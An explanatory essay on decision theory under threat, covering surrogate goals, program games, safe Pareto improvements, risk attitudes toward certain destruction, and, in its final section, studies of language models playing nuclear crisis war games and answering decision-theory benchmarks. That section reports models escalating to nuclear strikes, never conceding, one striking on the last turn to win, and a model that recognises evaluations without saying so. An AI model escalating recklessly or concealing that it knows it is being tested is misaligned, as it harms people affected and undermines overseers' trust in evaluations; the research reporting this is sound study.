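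Another difficulty is that Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere in her surrogate goal puts pressure only on her. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may prefer the original threat. The family could coordinate on related goals, but Baumann doesn't know how a large number of agents would do this.

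Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that the new values are unstable, because Alice now has a reason to protect herself from threats about spheres by adopting another surrogate goal or by ceasing to care about spheres. Baumann suggests that she could also come to value keeping her new values. He adds that a follower of UDT wouldn't need to change her values, because she could adopt a policy of responding to threats about the sphere as if it mattered. But this brings back the dispute over Bomb, since when Bob makes his threat, she has to give up something she values to prevent something she doesn't mind.

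### Programs that read each other

Surrogate goals need only one side to change. If both sides can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, they have more options. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program that Preston McAfee proposed in 1984 for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because the other player's copy would then defect.

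This solution works only if each side can read the code that the other will actually run. It also works much better in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious agreement, than in Chicken, where each side prefers a different agreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how reading code can fail to prevent a clash. In their Scheduling Game, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting takes place and both people get 0.

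The first person might expect the second to submit a program that chooses Slot 2 unless the other program is "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. This would be sensible, because the program gets Slot 2 against programs that yield and avoids a clash with one that doesn't. But the first person's best reply to it is "always Slot 1", which gets her 3. If the only other possibility is that the second person submits "always Slot 2", "always Slot 1" is her best choice whenever she thinks the flexible program is more than one-third likely. The second person can reason in the same way. They then submit "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and the meeting never happens, even though each program could read the other.

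### Safe Pareto improvements

It is hard to say what two sides in Chicken should agree to if nobody knows how they would otherwise play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better choice depends on which equilibrium they would reach in Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty because it changes how a game is played in a way that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone.

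*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission. By default, the commissions raise armies, because a country with an army can invade one without. Each commission then either demands the desert or refrains, and if both demand it, a devastating war follows.

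The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and send only a leader to make any demand. If both leaders demand the desert, nobody fights. But the commissions must evaluate that outcome as if it were a war.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
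| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs with or without armies, so they should make the same demands. Without armies, the countries get 1 each instead of −5 whenever they would have gone to war, and nothing else changes. The parliaments can therefore tell that having no armies is better without knowing how likely war was.

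Subtracting 1 from every payoff turns the game with armies into Chicken with D = 6. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability one sixth, war breaks out in 1 of 36 plays, and each country's expected payoff, before the subtraction, is about 0.83. Under the new instructions it is 1. If the commissions would otherwise always go to war, the new instructions would raise each country's payoff by 6.

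The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the rival does, and that removing such inferior options doesn't affect their play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider these assumptions very mild. But the assumptions only concern the commissions, and the parliaments also have to trust each other. If Bobbesia disarms and Aliceland secretly doesn't, Aliceland gets 5 and Bobbesia gets −5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the game without armies if the other side has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form an equilibrium if each country gets at least as much by default as it could secure against a hostile rival.

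The instructions must also be public and binding, which would be hard for real countries to arrange. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for improvements that require only promises the other side can later tell were broken, such as a promise to disarm. A promise about how a commission evaluates outcomes would be harder to check. If Aliceland secretly told its commission that a clash of leaders was harmless, the commission would always demand the desert, because without armies, demanding it leaves Aliceland better off by 1 whatever Bobbesia does.

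In a longer version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe improvements that require only one player to give unusual instructions. In their example, one robot manages a shared resource and restricts access to it because a second robot has an incentive to steal. If the second robot's owner commits it not to steal, the first no longer needs to restrict access.

### Renegotiating after a clash

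Two sides may agree to avoid war but disagree about what should replace it. In the Scheduling Game, the first person wants to turn every clash into a meeting in Slot 1, and the second prefers Slot 2. This "selection problem" could bring back the original dispute in a new form.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which uses programs that renegotiate. The simplest kind works like this:

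1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its owner's default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. If they don't, it plays what its default program would have played.

For example, when "always Slot 1" meets "always Slot 2", two programs willing to renegotiate could move the meeting to Slot 3, giving both people 1 instead of 0. Assuming nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, no player expects to lose by using one.

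In a more elaborate version, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's set, and a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, each player can guarantee at least the payoff of their least favourite efficient outcome, without the players first agreeing on a particular compromise. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the Scheduling Game, this guaranteed minimum is 1 for each person.

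In Chicken, the minimum is −1, the payoff for yielding alone. If the drivers can arrange to lose only 1 each, perhaps by both paying a fine, renegotiation can replace a collision at −10 with −1 for each. A driver who offered to replace the collision with 0 would reward stubbornness, because a rival would get more by clashing with her than by yielding.

But even a fallback of −1 removes the reason to yield. If the other driver holds out, yielding and holding out now both give −1. If the other driver yields, holding out gives 1 and yielding gives 0. If both drivers see this, they both hold out and each loses 1 every time. In the original equilibrium with D = 10, each lost only 0.1 on average. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only the minimum. The fallback helps whenever the drivers would have collided without it, but it can hurt if it makes them hold out more often.

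Insurance can have a similar effect when it makes people careless. The remedy works as intended only if each side makes the same demands it would have made if the disaster were still possible. That is why the commissions have to treat a harmless clash as a war and Alice has to dread the sphere. A side that suspects its rival of raising its demands has good reason to reject the arrangement. One suggestion is to adopt surrogate goals before making any other decisions about bargaining, so that whoever sets the demands has something to lose if threats against the surrogate are carried out. An agent that has already committed to its demands can no longer do this.

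## When is certain destruction better than a gamble?

In Bomb, blackmail and nuclear deterrence, the argument for accepting destruction depends on how someone else responds to the agent's policy. Now suppose an agent must choose between certain destruction and a gamble, and nobody has predicted her choice or will ever learn of it. Could she still have a good reason to choose destruction?

### If nothing is worse than destruction

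A person has no reason to choose certain destruction over a gamble if destruction is the worst thing that can happen, because the gamble can't turn out worse and might turn out better. Decision theorists call this dominance. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan defines one act as dominating another if it leads to at least as good an outcome in every state of the world and a strictly better one in at least one state.

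CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend the gamble, because even its worst outcome is no worse than destruction. This is true however likely each outcome is and whether or not her choice affects the odds. The dominance argument therefore avoids the objection it faces in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers rely on it and one-boxers answer that the agent's choice is evidence about what the box contains.

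Preferring certain destruction to a gamble makes sense only if the gamble might lead to something even worse, if it might leave other people worse off, or if there is a policy reason to choose destruction. In Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), for example, a small country deters invasion by being disposed to resist even if resistance would be suicidal.

The strongest candidates for outcomes worse than destruction are those that are worse than death and hard to escape, such as torture by someone who keeps the victim alive. If an agent can escape a bad outcome by choosing death, that outcome can't be much worse for her than destruction. During the Cold War, for example, people argued about whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, thought that most people in the West would find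 life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already living under it did. He added that anyone who disagreed could still choose death after the Soviets took over.

### How likely must the good outcome be?

Suppose that destruction is worth −100, and that the gamble gives 0 with probability p and −1,000 otherwise. Then

EU(gamble) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1,000) = −1,000(1 − p).

Certain destruction is worth −100, while the gamble has an expected value of −1000(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent escapes unharmed. The gamble is therefore better when p is above 0.9, and destruction is better when p is below 0.9. At p = 0.8, the gamble is worth −200, so destruction is the better choice even though the agent would probably escape unharmed by gambling.

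More generally, if the bad outcome is worth −W, the gamble is better when p is above 1 − 100/W.

| Utility of the bad outcome | The gamble is better when p is above |
|---|---|
| −100 | 0 |
| −120 | 16.7% |
| −200 | 50% |
| −1,000 | 90% |
| −10,000 | 99% |

The −120 row could represent a captive who loses another 20 before she manages to end her life. Being able to escape lowers the threshold from 90% to about 17%, so an agent who is unsure whether she could escape should want to find out before she chooses destruction.

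She may also find it hard to say how bad the bad outcome is. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* points out that people may have no determinate preference between some outcomes, rather than one they have trouble discovering. If she can say only that the torture would be between 3 and 30 times as bad as death, the threshold lies somewhere between 67% and 97%, and expected utility gives her no definite answer at p = 0.8.

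### Extra caution about risk

Someone who prefers a sure £10 to an even chance of £20 may think the second ten pounds matters less than the first. The figures −100 and −1,000 already include this kind of caution, because they measure how much each outcome matters to the agent.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that a rational agent may be cautious in another way. According to *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), expected utility theory describes an agent only by how strongly she believes things and how strongly she values outcomes. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak adds the agent's attitude to risk as a separate component. Two agents with the same beliefs and values could then rationally choose differently because one cares more about how badly things might go.

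Buchak calls her theory risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* sets out the formula. Order the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum starts at i = 2, Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. She starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability that she will get at least that much. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of only 25%.

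With this weighting, the gamble between 0 and −1,000 is worth

−1,000 + p² × 1,000.

This is better than −100 when p² is above 0.9, or p is above about 0.949. The agent's extra caution raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%. With r(p) = p¹⁰, which represents extreme caution, the threshold would be about 99%.

But no amount of this caution can justify choosing destruction if destruction is the worst outcome. The gamble is then worth −100 + r(p) × 100, which is above −100 as long as the agent gives the chance of survival any weight.

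*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the objection that if an agent departs from expected utility, her preferences no longer match her estimates of what her options are worth. At p = 0.92, for example, her best estimate of the gamble's utility is −80, which is 20 better than the −100 of certain destruction. But with the p² weighting, she values the gamble at about −154 and so chooses destruction. Buchak's theory allows this, because an estimate averages over the good and bad outcomes and a person gets only one of them. That reply is sensible for someone who faces the choice once, but less convincing for someone who faces many similar choices, because the average is then a good guide to how she will do overall.

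### Maximin and disaster avoidance

Under the maximin rule, an extreme form of caution, an agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of probabilities. The worst outcome of the gamble is −1,000 and that of destruction is −100, so she chooses destruction unless p is exactly 1. She would kill herself to avoid a one in a billion chance of torture. If the gamble's worst outcome is destruction itself, the two options rank equally under maximin, although only the gamble offers a chance of survival.

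Rules that prioritise avoiding catastrophe have some appeal because formal utility maximisation can fail to prevent catastrophes that would be fairly cheap to prevent, as Ayres and Sandilya (1986) found in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*. But such rules are hard to combine with ordinary life. Someone who never accepted a higher risk of death for something less important couldn't drive across town to see a friend. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two versions of the precautionary principle, which illustrate how hard it is to follow the principle while accepting any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

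Maximin makes most sense for an agent who has no idea how likely the outcomes are. Stefánsson observes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on whether the agent has numerical probabilities, can only say which outcomes are more likely than others, or can't even say that.

In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), Kavka considers a superpower that must choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by its rival, which would be a lesser disaster. He argues that neither expected utility nor maximin plausibly applies to this choice. He proposes instead the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which says that it is rational to choose the option that makes a disaster of any kind least likely. The principle applies only under what he calls two-dimensional uncertainty, where the chooser can confidently rank the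 probabilities and the utilities but has no reliable numbers for either.

Kavka thought this principle favoured nuclear deterrence over unilateral disarmament, because he judged war under deterrence to be less likely than domination under disarmament. McMahan replied that this comparison isn't enough, because deterrence could also end in domination and disarmament could also end in war. The total risk of disaster therefore depends on four probabilities.

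Suppose deterrence carries a 3% chance of war and a 2% chance of domination, for a total of 5%, and disarmament would cut the chance of war to 0.5%. If disarmament would raise the chance of domination to 4%, its total is 4.5% and the principle favours disarmament. If it would raise that chance to 10%, its total is 10.5% and the principle favours deterrence. The four probabilities rank in the same order in both cases, so someone who knows only that order can't tell which policy makes disaster less likely.

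McMahan also rejects the idea that only the total matters. He proposes that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. If disarmament lowers the chance of war by 2.5 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 2 points, to 4%, it passes this test. If it raises the chance of domination by 8 points, to 10%, the increase is too large for the test to settle which policy is better. But if war were ten times as bad as domination, disarmament would have the lower expected harm in both cases.

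For an agent who faces certain destruction, Kavka's principle of disaster avoidance recommends the opposite of maximin. Her destruction is itself a disaster, so if she doesn't gamble, the probability of disaster is 1. The gamble lowers that probability as long as p is above zero, so the principle recommends gambling even when torture is 99% likely.

| Rule | Takes the gamble between 0 and −1,000 when | Takes the gamble between 0 and −100 when |
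|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p is above 90% | p is above 0 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | p is above about 95% | p is above 0 |
| Maximin | p is 1 | p is 1; otherwise indifferent |
| Disaster avoidance | p is above 0 | p is above 0 |

Kavka would not apply his principle to this table, because the agent has exact numbers. He also concedes that when disaster is likely whatever one does, avoiding it is "a rather forlorn hope" and it matters more to keep the disaster small. McMahan, on the other side, concedes that if disarmament made domination almost certain, it might be rational to prefer deterrence, even if disarmament didn't raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. So both agree that an agent sometimes has reason to pursue a chance of avoiding every disaster and sometimes to accept the lesser one. Neither says exactly how small that chance must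 be before she should stop pursuing it.

### When others would be destroyed too

So far, only the agent has had anything to lose. If the outcomes also affect other people, her choice can change completely, in either direction.

Suppose a spy can either take poison or try to escape. If she is captured, she loses 50 herself, compared with 100 if she dies. But her captors will learn the names of 20 colleagues and kill them, at a loss of 100 each. The total loss from a failed escape is 2,050, so poison is better unless the chance of escaping is above about 95%. A purely selfish spy would try to escape, because nothing that could happen to her is worse than death. The dominance argument applies only if the utilities include everything the agent cares about.

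If the agent's destruction would also kill five bystanders, while the gamble endangers only her, destruction is worth −600. The gamble between 0 and −1,000 is then better if its chance of success is above 40%. With nine or more bystanders, she should take the gamble if it has any chance of success.

If the bystanders would share her fate whatever she chooses, every number is multiplied by six and the threshold returns to 90%, as it was when she was alone. But she is now deciding about their lives as well as her own. Some of them may fear torture less than she does or want to take their chances, and her willingness to die doesn't give her the authority to make that choice for them.

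McMahan argued that Soviet domination would leave people who preferred death free to choose it, while nuclear destruction would kill even those who preferred to live. Likewise, if 30% of a population would rather die than submit, yielding leaves them that choice, while destruction overrides the other 70%. The argument fails if the conqueror can stop people from killing themselves, and it hardly applies to small children.

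Being more cautious with other people's lives than with our own leads to a strange result in this case, even though it may seem right. At p = 0.92, an agent who adopts the p² weighting out of concern for the bystanders chooses certain destruction and kills them all, whereas an agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble for everyone.

Some people would object to killing the bystanders even if doing so lowered the expected number of deaths. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing someone, as a driver does when she speeds an ill person to hospital, from risking becoming a deliberate killer, as a mild young man does when he joins a violent gang. An agent who takes the gamble deliberately risks the bystanders' lives, while one who chooses certain destruction for them deliberately kills them. Moral absolutists, who think that deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong,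 could therefore accept the gamble but not the certain destruction. They would reject nuclear retaliation for the same reason.

McMahan also considers the argument that, since each of us should be willing to risk death to defend our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction. He replies that a person may be willing to risk her life only because she expects others to survive if she fails. It doesn't follow that everyone is willing to risk everyone's lives, especially when this also puts future generations at risk.

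### Ignoring very small probabilities

If the bad outcome is terrible enough, an agent who maximizes expected utility should choose certain destruction even when the gamble is almost certain to turn out well. Suppose a stranger tells her to destroy herself or he will use magical powers to cause harm worth −10³⁰. She thinks there is only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that he is telling the truth. Ignoring him has an expected utility of −10³⁰/10²⁴ = −1,000,000, which is far worse than −100, the utility of destruction, so she should destroy herself.

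In a preprint about AI agents, Razdan describes the same weakness with promises instead of threats. If someone promises an agent a reward R for doing something she dislikes, and she gives the promise a probability p, she should do it whenever p × U(R) is greater than the harm to her. The other person can make R as large as he likes without ever having to deliver it. Razdan concludes that an agent should ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff.

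One participant in *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, an online discussion of a decision problem about AI, would ignore very small probabilities in some cases. He imagines one option that is almost certain to save five lives and another that almost certainly saves one, but has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of saving an unimaginably large number. If he faced the choice once, he would save the five, because he doesn't expect to see the unlikely outcome. If he faced it repeatedly, he would choose the other option. Two other participants replied that expected utility theory applies to single choices too, and that his choices imply he doesn't really value lives in proportion to their number. It is unclear what counts as a single choice. If a person ignores a risk of 1 in 10¹⁰ on each of ten billion occasions, the chance that the bad outcome happens at least once is about 63%.

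Razdan bases his cutoff on the agent's reliability. Any agent has some chance of being badly mistaken about its whole situation, perhaps because of a hardware fault or deception. He suggests that this chance is 1 in 10¹⁰ or less for a well-designed AI system. If a hypothesis is less likely than such a mistake, he argues, a malfunction better explains any evidence for it. No evidence could then make the hypothesis credible, so the agent may as well disregard it.

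This argument overlooks how strongly each explanation predicts the evidence, which we need to know as well as how likely each was beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but someone who looks through the pack can easily know its order. A malfunction might make her see the wrong order, but it was very unlikely to make her see this particular one.

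The pack of cards also illustrates an objection that Razdan attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow. If every possible outcome is unlikely enough, an agent with a fixed cutoff ignores everything that could happen. Razdan follows the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who lets the cutoff vary with the situation but never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This prevents the agent from ignoring every outcome, but she could still ignore too many. Suppose a reactor could explode in a billion slightly different accidents, each with a probability of 1 in 10¹¹, for a total risk of 1%. The most likely outcome, at 99%, is that nothing happens, so Smith's condition permits a cutoff of 1 in 10¹⁰. If the agent treats each accident as a separate outcome, she ignores the entire risk. She can avoid this by grouping the accidents, but then her choice depends on how she groups them.

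Putting a limit on utility would also protect the agent from the stranger. If nothing can be worse than −1,000, a threat with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴ barely lowers her expected utility. Razdan objects that this changes what the agent values merely to suit the decision theory. The limit also has a moral drawback, because once a disaster is close to it, killing a thousand times as many people hardly counts as worse.

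Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that no theory avoids such problems altogether. A reckless theory implies that we should risk great gains for an enormous prize, however small the chance of winning it. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes give up any gain, however great, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

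The difficulty appears when we adapt the problem to losses. Certain destruction is surely preferable to a 99.9% chance of something a million times worse. That 99.9% chance, in turn, seems preferable to a slightly smaller chance of something another million times worse. We can continue in this way, multiplying the probability by 0.999 and the harm by a million at each step, and it always seems better to accept the slightly more likely but far smaller harm. After about 55,000 steps, the probability has fallen to 1 in 10²⁴. If "better than" carries over from one step to the next, certain destruction is preferable to a gamble that will almost certainly do no harm. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step is wrong or deny that the comparisons carry over.

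A cutoff stops the chain, but it can also make an agent ignore dangers that deserve attention. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, points out that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that we can't know whether it is without judging how bad the disaster would be. An agent with a cutoff skips that judgement for any risk below it. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than his cutoff. That is true at 1 in 10¹⁰, but he also allows designers to raise the cutoff for extra protection against deception, and each increase makes the agent ignore more real dangers.

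In Bomb, the effect of a cutoff depends on when the agent applies it. If she applies it before the forecast, she ignores the 1 in 10²⁴ chance of an error, and the policy of taking Left costs her nothing. If she applies it after she has seen the bomb, taking Left is no longer unlikely to kill her, so the cutoff doesn't affect her choice. The cutoff therefore can't settle whether she should judge the policy or the act.

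A cutoff removes a safeguard from the policy of taking Left. Suppose the agent isn't the last person in the universe and the bomb would also prevent the lives of 10²⁰ future people. At $10 million each, the loss would be $10²⁷, so the policy of taking Left would cost $1,000 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. UDT would then recommend Right. With a cutoff, it would still recommend Left, however many lives were at stake.

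## How do present AI systems behave under threat?

Researchers can give a language model the role of nation N's leaders and watch what it does. Language models are AI systems that learn to write from huge amounts of text, and developers then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

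### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne, who teaches defence studies at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had more and better nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a numerical value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

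The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Twelve of the games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could last up to 40 turns. Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher.

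In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a strike against a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
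|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's chart of these results counts the accidents as the model's own behaviour. Payne explains the accidents in his main text, but he still writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. Accidents may have affected the table's other columns too, since an accident that escalates a nuclear threat against enemy forces by a single step turns it into a tactical strike.

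The first column also includes some moves that were only threats, because the ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike. This probably makes little difference to the 95% figure, because Payne reports only three occasions when a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne's university, King's College London, understates the finding in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which describes the models as "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios.

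### Did any model give way?

Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, even if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless gave way when there was no deadline. It answered its rivals' escalation with weaker moves, lost territory, and lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It had the stronger nuclear forces, but its rivals learned that it wouldn't use them. Like the victim in the small threat game who is known to yield, it attracted pressure that a more stubborn player might have avoided.

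GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in all eight of its games with a deadline, compared with one of its six open-ended games. It won six of the eight. In two of them, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, as it had before, on the turn when GPT-5.2's attack ended the game.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely worked. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and after 27% of them the rival chose a lower action on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with about the same success rate. After actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, rivals backed down 18% of the time according to one part of the paper and 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to another.

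These figures are weak evidence about deterrence. Payne counts a threat as a failure if the rival's next action stays at the same level, but a threat meant to prevent an attack succeeds if the rival does not escalate. We would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

The games between copies of the same model show that believing a rival's threats doesn't necessarily lead to caution. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's statements, but they played for 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

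### What the rules and prompts encouraged

The scoring gave the models little reason to concede. A higher action gained territory and a lower one lost it. Losing narrowly was no better than losing badly, so a model that was about to lose could not make its result in the game any worse.

In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for a mining concession that would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that a tactical nuclear strike "could invite retaliation" but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched the strike and won. Claude had no chance to retaliate because the game ended on that turn.

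A real government would have to consider what happened after a strike. Suppose that losing the concession is worth −10, nuclear retaliation is worth −1,000, and a strike that brings no retaliation is sure to win the concession without other losses. Striking is then better only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. That chance was zero in the game, so GPT-5.2's choice made sense if its only goal was to win. But this is still one of the more worrying results, because the worst prospect GPT-5.2 faced in the prompt was economic and technological decline.

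Other prompts put much more pressure on the models. In one scenario, both sides were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." If a leader believes this and cares only about her own country, the dominance argument favours striking, since nothing that follows could be worse for her country. Another scenario mentioned the taboo on using nuclear weapons but added that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with.

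The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, describing one as unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played this leader, it applied the same phrase to itself and called its unpredictability a tool. Payne counts this as evidence of Gemini's strategic character. He responds to the worry that the prompts shaped such behavior by saying that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in either role. That is good evidence that the models differ, but we still don't know how any of them would act without an assigned role.

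It is also unclear whether the models treated the crises as fiction. Claude justified one threat against cities partly by citing "the instruction" that its opportunity might not come again, as a player might cite the rules of a game. Reading a model's reasoning can't settle this, because a model may not mention that it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully, but in a war game it may instead escalate more freely because it knows that nobody will die.

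War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls Payne's work thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Payne says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings, and newer models may behave differently.

### Earlier and later war games

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran war game simulations with off-the-shelf language models. These included older versions of ChatGPT and Claude as well as Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne reports that several of the models tended to escalate even in simplified conflicts.

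Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the study, later said that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation. "We don't really know why that is," she added, in an interview quoted by Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. Payne's models are much newer, and their failure to make even symbolic concessions fits her description. But his scoring penalised concessions, so we can't tell from his results whether the models would concede if the rules gave them a reason to.

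Neither result shows whether people would have done better in the same game. Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises knew that people would die. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and co-authors made a fairer comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented.

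*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices in a nuclear crisis depend on the language of the prompt, changing nothing else. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country competing with another, Beta, for a resource called oranium. In each round, both countries choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The experimenters script the first nine rounds, in which the conflict steadily escalates, and the model chooses only Alpha's final move. Because the history is always the same, any systematic difference in that move must come from the language. The advice in the paper's full title, "asking it in Japanese", implies that language does affect the choice.

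Only Alpha has nuclear weapons in this experiment, and a launch eliminates Beta, so it doesn't test mutual destruction. But its design reflects a problem for all such research, which is that models may refuse to answer direct questions. When the experimenters asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, especially Claude Sonnet. The experimenters used a game instead because it gave the models a range of options and a story to interpret. A model's refusal to discuss a nuclear strike is therefore poor evidence that it wouldn't order one in a game.

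### What models say about decision theory

Other researchers have asked language models about decision theory itself. The main test is DTBench, which builds on a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands problems like Newcomb's, where its choice is evidence of what similar agents will do. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

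*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on the questions that have correct answers, compared with 40% for random guessing. This shows that the model can work out what each decision theory recommends, but it doesn't show which theory the model would follow.

As models have become better at these questions, they have also tended to turn away from CDT. On the benchmark, the correlation between the two was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was about 0.8 across all the models tested, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. The cause is unclear. One suggestion is that Anthropic's models learn from text on or influenced by LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour FDT or UDT.

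A model's preference for EDT over CDT on DTBench tells us little about how it would respond to a threat. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most DTBench questions, but in Bomb and Mechanical Blackmail, EDT gives the same answer as CDT and FDT gives a different one.

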